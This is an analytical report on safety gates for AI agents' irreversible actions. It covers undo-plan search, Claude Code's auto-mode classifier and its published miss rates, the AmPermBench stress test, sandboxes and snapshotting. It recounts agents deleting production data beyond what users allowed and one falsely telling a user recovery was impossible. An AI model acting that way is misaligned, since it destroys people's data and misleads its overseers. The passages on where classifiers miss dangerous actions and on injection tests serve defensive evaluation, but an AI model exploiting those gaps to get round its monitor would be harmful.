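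Suppose an agent proposes two changes. The first has an exact inverse with a weight of 0.95. The second has a compensation with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The plan's score is the lower of the two, 0.72, which is below the 0.80 threshold, so the gate blocks the calls. If the loss were 0.1, the second change would score 0.81 and the gate would allow them.

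No language model takes part in the decision, so the same relations and state always produce the same verdict, and a person can trace a refusal to one hand-written line. The score is harder to interpret. A step scores 0.72 if the author is 90 per cent confident of a compensation that loses a fifth of the value, or 72 per cent confident of an exact inverse. Someone might accept a known fee and still refuse to rely on an uncertain undo.

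The weakest-step rule also ignores the length of the plan. A plan with ten undo steps that each score 0.81 passes as easily as a plan with one. If the weights were independent probabilities of success, the chance that all ten steps worked would be 0.81¹⁰, or about 12 per cent. Kang and colleagues don't present the weights as probabilities, but fees also accumulate with each step. POLAR calculates the total loss, but uses it only to choose among plans that have already passed.

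In practice, the score took only four values among 979 plans that POLAR approved: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. Each value was tied to a tier and its weights.

### What the benchmark showed

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Each of six models attempted 50 tasks three times in each domain, giving 150 runs per combination of model, domain and safety method. The table shows how much POLAR changed the mean reward, the benchmark's task score, compared with the same agent without a gate.

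| Model | Airline reward without a gate | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

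POLAR raised the reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 in the airline domain, while the two strongest models lost reward in both airline and retail. Many runs ended in errors, so the researchers also compared the two versions using only the tasks and trials that both had completed. Gemini's gain shrank to 0.067 and could have been due to chance, but the other three airline gains and the two largest retail losses persisted.

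Kang and colleagues suggest a possible explanation that fits this pattern, though they did not test it. A weak agent makes many wrong changes, so refusing some of them helps, while a strong agent's changes are mostly right, so refusing them spoils the task. The gain shrank as a model's unguarded reward rose, but the gain is calculated partly from that reward, so random variation in the reward would produce some of the same trend.

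If refusals explain the gains, the search for an undo may have contributed little. Kang and colleagues tested this by removing tiers from POLAR for Qwen3-8B in the airline domain:

| Relations the search could use | Change in reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1, 2 and 3 | +0.080 | 0.013 to 0.147 |
| Tiers 1 and 2 | +0.073 | 0.020 to 0.127 |
| Tiers 1 and 3 | +0.087 | 0.027 to 0.147 |
| Tier 1 only | +0.087 | 0.020 to 0.153 |
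| All three, with irreversible calls let through | +0.060 | −0.007 to 0.127 |

The fourth row is for a search restricted to tier 1 relations. The airline domain has none, so the search can't find an undo for anything and the gate refuses almost every change. This version gained as much as the complete system. The rows come from separate runs, each with its own comparison, and the intervals overlap, so the experiment can't rank the versions. It also gives no evidence that finding undo plans worked better than refusing almost every change, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to show an advantage over a trivial blocker.

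Results from a simpler gate support the same reading. This gate used a registry of compensations adapted from SagaLLM, with no scores or tiers. It cut GPT-OSS-120B's reward in the retail domain from 0.455 to 0.211, while POLAR cut it to 0.213. The simpler gate did better than POLAR for both of the strongest models in the airline domain.

### What the gate blocked

POLAR refused 1,745 calls across the six models. In 910 cases it found no acceptable undo, and in 833 it stopped at an effect that left the system. The other two exceeded the search's depth limit. Nobody labelled the refused calls as harmful or harmless, so the false-positive rate and the amount of harm prevented are unknown. A higher reward doesn't establish either, because reward measures how well the agent did the task.

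In retail, the gate mostly blocked returns and exchanges of delivered items and cancellations of pending orders. For GPT-OSS-120B, it blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges. A return is the compensating action for a purchase, so a gate that requires an undo for every change will also block actions that are themselves undos. Customers had presumably asked for many of these returns, and Kang and colleagues think blocking them may explain the lost reward.

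Tier 5 has the same defect. One of its examples is handing a customer over to a human agent, which scores 0 because the handover can't be undone. A gate that applied this rule strictly would stop the agent from passing a difficult case to a person, even though that is often the agent's safest option.

The airline refusals depended more on the threshold than the retail ones did. Kang and colleagues examined 996 logged decisions for which the search had found at least one candidate plan. In the airline domain, a threshold of 0.80 left an acceptable plan for only 37 per cent of these decisions, while 0.50 would have left one for all of them. In retail, lowering the threshold made no difference. The researchers didn't measure the reward at other thresholds, so they can't say whether 0.80 is a good choice for an airline.

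### A plan that exists only in the description

A planner's result holds only for the world as described. If a planning description of Git listed a soft reset as the inverse of a commit but left out the marker files Git keeps during a merge, the planner would find a reverse plan even for a commit made in the middle of a merge. That plan would not fully undo the commit in Git, because a soft reset does not restore the marker files.

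POLAR doesn't run the undo plans it finds or simulate the state after the proposed call. Its scoring rules require checking any limit on an undo in that later state, but the version Kang and colleagues tested checked the state before the call. Suppose an airline allows one free change per booking. The allowance is still there before the agent makes a change, so the gate counts the undo as available. But the change uses up the allowance, and changing back costs money. In the planners' terms, POLAR's plan is at most weak, since it describes an undo that could succeed.

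Agents also have trouble carrying out a recovery. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures the ability to recover separately from the ability to do a task, reports results for 2,880 pairs of runs on 12 test workflows. Agents passed the control run in 2,406 pairs and recovered in 1,124 of those (47 per cent). The results show that an agent that can do a task may still fail to repair it, although the benchmark doesn't test plans that a gate found in advance.

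Waghmare and Sufi argue that an undo justifies letting an agent act alone only if it meets the conditions for a simple undo, the method of restoring the state has been verified, and later work is protected. POLAR's search finds an undo plan that nobody has verified, and its relations cannot represent a colleague's later edits.

### Writing the relations by hand

Someone has to write the relations for each new set of tools, and Kang and colleagues didn't measure how long that takes or how often people make mistakes. An incomplete description is more dangerous than none. If a tool has no relations, the gate finds no undo and refuses the call. If the relations record that a second tool reverses the first but omit that the first also emails the customer, the gate finds the undo and lets the call through.

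A language model could draft the relations from a tool's documentation, and POLAR's design includes a prompt for this. Drafting them this way saves typing, but a person must approve the drafts before they affect any decision. The reinforcement learning systems avoided handwritten relations by trying actions out, which an agent can't safely do on a live service.

### Code that no search can classify

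All these methods depend on a fixed list of actions with declared effects. An agent that can write and run its own scripts has no such list. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if a property concerns what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.

No program can always tell in advance whether a script will do something irreversible. Suppose an agent writes a script that runs a calculation and then deletes a shop's only copy of its order data. The script deletes the data if and only if the calculation finishes, so a program that could always predict whether such a script would delete anything could also tell whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that.

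Morak and colleagues' undecidability result arises only because their most general definition accepts any logical condition on the starting state, and it no longer holds once the set of objects is fixed. The limit on scripts, by contrast, remains even if the starting state is known exactly. A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle try every case, but there would be far too many.

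Checking is still useful despite both results, because a program can recognise many safe scripts and many dangerous ones if it can also return "unknown". A gate that treats "unknown" as irreversible will never let a dangerous script through because of an inconclusive check, but it will stop some harmless ones. A more permissive gate will let some dangerous scripts through.

A harness can sometimes run a script on a copy of the files and databases and check what changed before committing anything, instead of predicting the script's effects. Chen and colleagues' prototype does this for local changes. The copy has to include everything the script can reach. A request to an outside company's service, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's volume, takes effect on the real system even if the script ran on a copy, unless the harness also holds back outgoing requests.

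## Language models as judges of reversibility

The Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025 was wrong about whether he could recover it, since a rollback worked. According to Fortune (2025), the live database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the system was under a change freeze at the time. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed every version of the database was gone.

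The agent ran a destructive command during a freeze, then wrongly classified the recoverable deletion as irreversible. Such a misclassification does little harm before an action, because a gate that relies on it will request an unnecessary confirmation. After an action it can lead to data loss, because a user who believes the agent may stop looking for a copy. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to the incident by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system and a planning-only mode, none of which depends on the model's ability to judge what it can undo.

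The PocketOS agent also wrongly called its deletion irreversible. Two cases from the news can't show how often models misjudge recovery, but they raise the question of whether any language model, either the one doing the work or a second one checking it, can classify an action before it runs.

### What the acting model can know

The acting model has more context than any other judge because it has read the files, seen the results of earlier calls and chosen the next call for a reason. But an action's class often depends on facts that don't appear in any tool result, such as whether a backup exists or what a token allows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists "honest mistakes" among the causes of dangerous actions, such as when an agent believes a shared resource is only for testing. Another cause is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than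 the user would approve. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to change the structure of a production database.

An agent that is uncertain can stop and ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code and found that 11 per cent of Claude's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Kang and colleagues have tried to train this habit with SAND, a method that teaches an agent to deliberate in words before it acts.

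These results show that a model sometimes pauses, but not whether it pauses before the right actions. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and its researchers didn't measure whether the pauses came before irreversible calls. Another reason not to rely on the acting model alone is that if it has already reasoned that a deletion is safe, asking it again is likely to produce the same argument.

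### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode gives the decision to a second model, which replaces most of the questions users would otherwise have to answer. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283.

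A tool call can meet three tiers of checks:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run at once. So do calls that the user's own rules allow, except for very broad rules, which auto mode sets aside.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the starting of subagents.

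The first two tiers use fixed labels, and only the third involves a model. For the second tier, Anthropic judged once, for the whole category, that edits inside a project can be undone.

According to Anthropic, the classifier is a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not influence the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results because a file or web page might contain planted instructions. Without the results, however, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent proposes to cancel job abc123 and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

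Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

Classification has two stages. In the first, the model says in a single token whether to block the call, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it says to block, the second stage gives the same model the same input and asks it to reason before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs on only a few.

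The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, in four groups. The first group covers irreversible loss and leaks, such as mass deletion of cloud storage. The others cover weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier checks each call against these rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

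The classifier has to decide whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, so reversibility is one consideration among several. It can approve a permanent deletion that the user clearly requested, and block a change that affects a colleague's work even if anyone could reverse it in a minute.

### Anthropic's published error rates

A false negative here is a dangerous action that the classifier lets through, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it misses. A false positive is an acceptable action that it blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of calls:

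| | False positives, 10,000 real calls by employees | False negatives, 52 real overeager actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but the share of overeager actions that get through rises from 6.6 to 17 per cent. A rate of 0.4 per cent means about 40 blocked calls out of 10,000. Anthropic doesn't state how many of the 10,000 were reads or project edits that would never reach the classifier. If many were, the rate among the calls the classifier judged would be higher.

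The 17 per cent figure corresponds to about 9 misses out of 52, a sample small enough that a standard 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had recognised that the command would delete something or overwrite shared history, but had accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. The classifier may therefore be better at recognising destructive actions than the 17 per cent miss rate implies. The finding doesn't show how well the classifier distinguishes repairable damage from permanent damage.

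### Comparing the classifier with people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

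The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. Both allowed 110.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the conditions favoured the classifier. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences, and their attention faded as the requests accumulated. A database administrator who reads one request about her own production system has better information and more at stake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The published comparison also gives no false-positive rate for either side, which matters because a reviewer who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

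Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for harm. A fully reversible change inside the user's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. Actions at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. People choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The scale also mixes reversibility with how many people an action affects, and deleting production rows would score 7 whether or not a backup existed.

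### A test built from ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found far higher error rates with a benchmark called AmPermBench. Its 128 requests cover four kinds of task, which are deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services, and deleting stored files. Each task comes in 32 wordings, which vary in how specific the request is, how many items it might cover and how important the affected system is. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for a particular ticket, and the queue also contains other people's jobs with similar names.

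A fixed rule uses the ticket, the owner and the environment to determine which items each request authorises. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in isolated containers with auto mode on and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus then labelled each action by comparing it with the list of authorised items. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unauthorised, stopped | Unauthorised, let through | Authorised, let through | Authorised, stopped | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
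|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 that the classifier judged | 27 | 64 | 47 | 22 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 that skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 42 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 89 | 22 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The overall false-negative rate is 64 percentage points above Anthropic's, and about 11 of those points come from auto mode's exemption for edits to project files. The 93 actions in the middle row were such edits, so they never reached the classifier. Without them, the rate falls to 70.3 per cent. The exemption relies on version control to make these edits safe, but this was a weaker assumption in the benchmark than in ordinary programming because some of the files stood for live operational records.

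Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic's 52 actions arose in ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed forbidden items next to permitted ones with similar names. Telling them apart often requires knowing who owns a job or file. That information is usually in a tool result, which the classifier doesn't see.

The labels also differ. Anthropic's set contains actions that a person objected to, while AmPermBench labels an action unsafe if it touches any item outside the authorised list, however easily someone could reverse it. Restarting the wrong service may cause only a short interruption and deleting the wrong stored file may lose it for good, but the benchmark counts each as one error. Of the 115 misses, 78 were in the task about stored files. Those files existed only in the simulation, so nobody could test whether an owner would have recovered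 them.

Ji and colleagues say that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent and describe their benchmark as a stress test. Their results also cover only one agent model, with one run per request, as of April 2026. Auto mode stopped 19.0 per cent of the unauthorised actions and 19.8 per cent of the authorised ones, so across the whole benchmark a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. The result varied by task, however, and auto mode could tell the two apart for cancelled jobs, where it stopped 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and 6 of 57 authorised ones.

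### Giving the judge more facts

A classifier that reads only the command has the same problem as a fixed label, because the command's class depends on the state in which it runs. For example, `git reset --hard` discards any uncommitted changes, which may be nothing or a day of work. Anthropic has since changed auto mode so that the classifier receives the repository's current status before it judges such a command. Auto mode also checks whether a push goes to a public or private destination, since code that is routine to push to a private repository can be a leak in a public one.

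Cursor, which makes the code editor that PocketOS was using, lets its classifier open and search files in the workspace before it decides. Cursor's reason is that the safety of a command like `python script.py` depends on the script's contents. Reading files also exposes the classifier to whatever text they contain, which is the risk that led Anthropic to withhold tool results.

There is some evidence that extra facts help. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The changes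 included new rules as well as new facts, so the improvement can't be credited to the facts alone.

### How many tool calls are irreversible

The consequences of any error rate depend on how common irreversible actions are. The only large estimate comes from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which found that 0.8 per cent of actions in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API "appear to be irreversible", such as sending an email to a customer.

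The judge was again a language model, Claude. It read each call along with the instructions and the conversation up to that point, then assigned the call to a category or answered that the context was insufficient to decide. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the calls themselves, but they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could.

The true share could differ for several reasons. Claude saw the conversation that led to each call but could not connect it to the agent's other sessions, so it would not know if a call in another session had deleted the only backup. It also could not tell real payments from simulated ones. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where many changes can be undone, and agents that take many small steps contribute more calls to the sample than agents that take few. Whether an email counts as irreversible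 also depends on the definition, since Zhai and colleagues class emails as compensable.

Labelling errors matter a great deal when the share is this small. Suppose Claude correctly labelled 83 per cent of irreversible calls and wrongly labelled 0.4 per cent of the others. A true share of about 0.5 per cent would then produce the observed 0.8 per cent:

0.005 × 0.83 + 0.995 × 0.004 ≈ 0.008

If Claude instead raised no false alarms but missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6 per cent. The estimate is good evidence that irreversible calls are a small minority of this traffic, but it could be off by a factor of two or more.

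Waghmare and Sufi classed 21.5 per cent of tools as irreversible, which is compatible with the estimate because they counted each tool once, however rarely agents call it.

### The error rates applied to 100,000 calls

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 tool calls and 0.8 per cent of them are irreversible. That gives 800 irreversible calls and 99,200 others. If the published error rates applied to irreversibility, a gate that tried to stop the 800 would perform as follows:

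| Error rates | Irreversible calls missed | Irreversible calls stopped | Other calls stopped | Share of stopped calls that are irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage alone (6.6% and 8.5%) | 53 | 747 | 8,432 | 8% |
| Anthropic, both stages (17% and 0.4%) | 136 | 664 | 397 | 63% |
| AmPermBench, all actions (81% and 19.8%) | 648 | 152 | 19,642 | 0.8% |

With the rates in the second row, most stops would be justified, but 136 irreversible calls would still run. With those in the third row, the gate would stop almost 20,000 harmless calls and only 152 irreversible ones. Irreversible calls would be no more common among the stopped calls than among all calls, so the gate would do about as well as stopping a fifth of the calls at random.

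These error rates measure how often a classifier stops unwanted actions, not how well it recognises irreversible ones, so the table illustrates scale and is not a forecast for any product. Sending a customer an email that the user asked for is irreversible but wanted, and auto mode should allow it. Cancelling a colleague's job is unwanted, though the colleague might be able to restart it.

The false-alarm count in the third row is also too high. Ji and colleagues counted only actions that changed something, and a gate can let reads through without running a model. If 70,000 of the 100,000 calls were reads, the false alarms would fall from 19,642 to about 5,800, while the 648 misses would remain.

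### Has anyone tested reversibility directly?

No published study appears to have asked a model which actions can be undone and then checked its answers by trying to undo them. Waghmare and Sufi's review of their registry comes closest, but it compared two sets of labels, and neither recorded what happened when someone attempted a recovery.

Another evaluation involved irreversible harm but did not test whether anyone could recognise it. For Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using text planted to make an agent leak data, commit fraud or steal passwords. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent even without a gate, so almost all of the protection came from the acting models, and the result is little evidence of how well the gate works.

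A direct test would be fairly easy to design, at least for local tools. Waghmare and Sufi's Git and SQLite scenarios already record which undo worked and which left something behind. Researchers could show a model the same tool, arguments and state, ask it to classify the action, and compare its answer with the recorded outcome. The merge in progress would be a good test case because the usual undo looks right but fails. Outside services would be harder to test, since the correct answer can depend on the provider's private backups.

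### Judging intent instead

InferAct, a method by Fang and colleagues, uses a language model to check an action before it runs, but the check concerns intent. According to Kang and colleagues, the model reasons about the beliefs and aims behind the action, and its verdict contains neither a score for reversibility nor a plan for undoing anything. Kang and colleagues adapted the method into a critic with two stages and compared it with POLAR, their search for an undo, on the same simulated customer-service tasks. The table gives the average reward across their six models, with each model weighted equally:

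| Domain | No gate | Critic adapted from InferAct | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.413 | 0.408 | 0.466 |
| Retail | 0.228 | 0.209 | 0.131 |
| Telecom | 0.101 | 0.122 | 0.100 |

The intent critic beat no gate in 9 of the 18 combinations of model and domain, and POLAR did in 8. POLAR did better than the critic for all six models in the airline domain, but the critic did better for five of the six in both retail and telecom. In retail, GPT-OSS-120B's reward fell by 0.054 with the critic and by 0.242 with POLAR.

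POLAR may have lost in retail because it refused returns that customers had asked for, whereas a judge of intent can recognise such requests and allow them. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, and Kang and colleagues caution that they tested an adaptation of InferAct that they had not validated as a reproduction.

### Predicting the result of an action

Instead of asking for a verdict, a harness could ask a model what a call would do and then judge the predicted result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes language models trained for this kind of prediction. At each step the model receives a description of the environment, the history of actions and results, and the next action, and it writes the result that it expects:

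predicted result = *f*(description, earlier results, actions including the next one)

The team trained the models on more than ten million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites, phones and tools reached through the Model Context Protocol. Training had three stages. The first gave the models general knowledge of how environments respond, the second taught them to reason before predicting, and the third rewarded accurate predictions. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model reasons about the size of the data and predicts that the computer will run out of memory. In another, an agent taps a "Buy Now" button on a phone, and the model predicts the checkout screen.

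The team uses these predictions to train agents in simulation, partly because agents can't practice on real systems where operations are irreversible. It doesn't propose using them as a gate. It reports that its models predict results significantly better than existing frontier models on a benchmark it built from real interactions.

Predicting what the agent will see is a limited test of reversibility, because two deletions can look the same to the agent when only one is recoverable. A request to delete a storage volume might return the same confirmation whether the provider destroys the data at once or keeps it for 48 hours. The recovery window would affect the model's prediction only if the description of the environment included it, and then the harness would already have the information needed to classify the deletion.

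A harness could also ask the model to predict the undo, for instance by simulating the deletion followed by a restore. The model might then write a convincing message that the restore had succeeded, even though the environment had no backup. This would be the opposite of the Replit agent's false statement that restoring was impossible, and more dangerous. Prediction is more useful for effects that follow from visible facts, such as which files a script will overwrite, but running the script on a copy of those files would answer that question without a model.

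### Sandboxes and their limits

One objection to all of these judges is that a gate shouldn't depend on a model's opinion at all. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* argues that dependable protection comes from operating-system isolation and network access control, and reports that Anthropic takes the same view. A sandbox enforces fixed limits on which files a program can open and which addresses it can contact. An agent with no route to the production database can't delete it, even if a model misjudges the command. A sandbox also makes the actions it allows easier to reverse, because changes to a disposable copy are easy to discard.

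In its account of auto mode, Anthropic replies that sandboxing is safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Ji and colleagues, whose results are the least favourable to the classifier, also treat sandboxes and classifiers as complementary. They say sandboxes prevent unintended damage to a system, while classifiers separate authorised from unauthorised actions within the permitted area.

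An agent that issues the shop's refunds must be able to reach the payment service, so the sandbox has to allow that connection. The sandbox can cap the amount, but it can't check whether the 80 dollars should go to this customer or to another one with a similar name. A language model can attempt that check by comparing the refund with what the staff asked for. The sandbox is better at protecting the storage volume. If repairing the order system never requires deleting a volume, the agent doesn't need permission to delete one.

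Fixed rules can take some context into account without a model. Waghmare and Sufi tested their session guard, which raises the class of outgoing calls after an agent has read data, on 2,158 recorded runs. In all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, the guard required approval for that action. A simpler rule based only on whether a tool reads or writes did so in 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. It does not depend on inferring anyone's intentions, but it works only because its designers knew in advance which sequence to look for.

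## Acting on a class that may be wrong

Labels, undo searches and model judges all misclassify some calls, so a gate often has to act on a class that is only probably right. Picking the most likely class is a poor way to decide, because one kind of error can do much more harm than the other. An unnecessary question takes a minute of someone's time, while letting the wrong deletion through can destroy a company's order data.

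### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a call has a chance *m* of being a mistake and a chance *q* of being irreversible. A mistake costs *L* if nobody can undo it and a smaller amount *l* if somebody can. A question costs *c*. If the person who answers always spots a mistake, asking pays when

*m* × (*q* × *L* + (1 − *q*) × *l*) > *c*

The left side is the expected loss if the gate lets the call through without asking.

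Say the shop's agent proposes to delete a storage volume, and one such call in a hundred is a mistake. Losing the data for good would cost 20,000 dollars, restoring them would take 20 dollars of staff time, and interrupting someone costs 2 dollars. Asking then pays when

0.01 × (20,000*q* + 20 × (1 − *q*)) > 2

This simplifies to 19,980*q* > 180, so asking has the lower expected cost when the chance of irreversibility exceeds about 0.9 per cent. If a model estimated a 98 per cent chance that the volume was recoverable, a gate that used only the more likely class would allow the deletion. The expected loss would be about 4.20 dollars, more than twice the cost of a question.

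The threshold also depends heavily on how often the agent makes mistakes:

| Chance that the call is a mistake | Asking pays if the chance of irreversibility exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.01% | 100%, so asking never pays |

The formula assumes that irreversible calls are no more likely to be mistakes than other calls. In practice, one false belief can lead an agent to make a call that is both mistaken and irreversible. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment, so the deletion seemed correct and harmless. If 5 per cent of irreversible calls are mistakes but only 1 per cent of the others are, the threshold falls from 0.9 per cent to about 0.18 per cent.

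Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy that assigns a response to each class. An agent may act alone if a call has no effect (R0), and may act and then notify someone if the change is restorable (R1). It asks or draws on a pre-approved budget if the action is compensable (R2), asks every time if recovery is hard (R3), and never acts alone if the action is irreversible (R4). The policy needs no estimates of *m* or *L*, which most companies would have to guess, but it treats the class as certain and does not account for the size of the loss.

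### What approval fatigue does to the rule

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. The 93 per cent figure doesn't prove carelessness by itself, because an attentive user would approve even more if 99 calls in 100 were fine. The experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6 per cent of planted dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention.

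If a person refuses only a share *r* of mistaken calls, a question prevents only that share of the expected loss, and asking pays when

*r* × *m* × (*q* × *L* + (1 − *q*) × *l*) > *c*

In the shop's case, the threshold for *q* rises from 0.9 to 1.9 per cent if staff catch half of the mistakes, and to 7.3 per cent if they catch 13.6 per cent. If they catch only 1 per cent, asking isn't worthwhile even when the deletion is certainly irreversible. The testers had nothing at stake, so staff deciding about their own order data would probably catch more than 13.6 per cent.

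*r* also depends on how many other questions people have answered that day. A gate that applied the rule to each call separately could ask so often that *r* fell and none of its questions were worth asking. It would do better to limit its questions to the calls with the largest expected losses.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by sending harmless-looking requests until the user approves them by reflex. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), a design for running agents that an attacker may already control, therefore limits how often the system can ask for approval. If nobody answers within 300 seconds, the system refuses the action. That is a sensible default for a deletion, but an agent working overnight could not complete any step that needs approval.

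A gate can also refuse a call without asking anyone. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks a call, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the process if no one is available. According to Anthropic, a wrong refusal then requires only one retry, which is usually less disruptive than interrupting a person. But the agent may try something worse next. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted the volume while trying to get past a credential problem.

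### Saving the prior state

The gate can also make a call easier to undo before letting it run. In the shop's example, copying the volume first reduces the expected loss by *m* × *q* × (*L* − *l*), or about 200*q* dollars. At a 5 per cent chance of irreversibility, the copy is worth about 10 dollars, while a question that catches 13.6 per cent of mistakes is worth about 1.40 dollars, less than it costs. The copy helps even if nobody was paying attention when the agent acted, provided someone discovers the mistake while the copy still exists.

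Waghmare and Sufi set conditions for lowering a call's class to R1 because of a saved copy:

- The deployment must declare what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep it.
- The harness must confirm that it has saved the copy before the call runs. If it can't, the call keeps its original class.
- The audit record must identify the copy, so that staff can find it later.
- The lower class covers only the saved object. Saving a private file doesn't lower the class of a payment, a change to access rights or an automated process that the edit sets off.

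Their program checks the declaration and the confirmation, but the deployment has to work out everything the call will change, make the copy, and keep it where the agent can't delete it.

### Does anything within a system's control have to be irreversible?

Fokou makes a strong claim for saving state: "No action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." In the accompanying implementation, the harness copies a file or configuration before the agent changes or deletes it. The agent can't alter the copy, and a user can restore it with a command. By default the harness keeps 100 copies for up to 30 days.

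For a configuration file that an agent overwrote yesterday, the claim holds. It is weaker in other cases, even on a company's own machines:

- **Many changes.** If the harness drops the oldest copies first, an agent that rewrites 300 files in one task will have pushed out the first 200 copies by the time it finishes.
- **Unrecognised changes.** The harness makes copies before actions that it classes as destructive. It checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents, so it may not know which files to copy.
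- **Databases.** Fokou's general principle covers database writes, but the description of the implementation mentions only files and configuration.

Restoring a copy also doesn't reverse the consequences of a change, and it can erase a colleague's later work.

Fokou excludes emails, published messages and calls to outside services from the claim, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions of this kind. The claim is true by definition if "domain of control" means whatever the system can save and restore, but the cases above are evidence against it if the term means the machines that a company runs.

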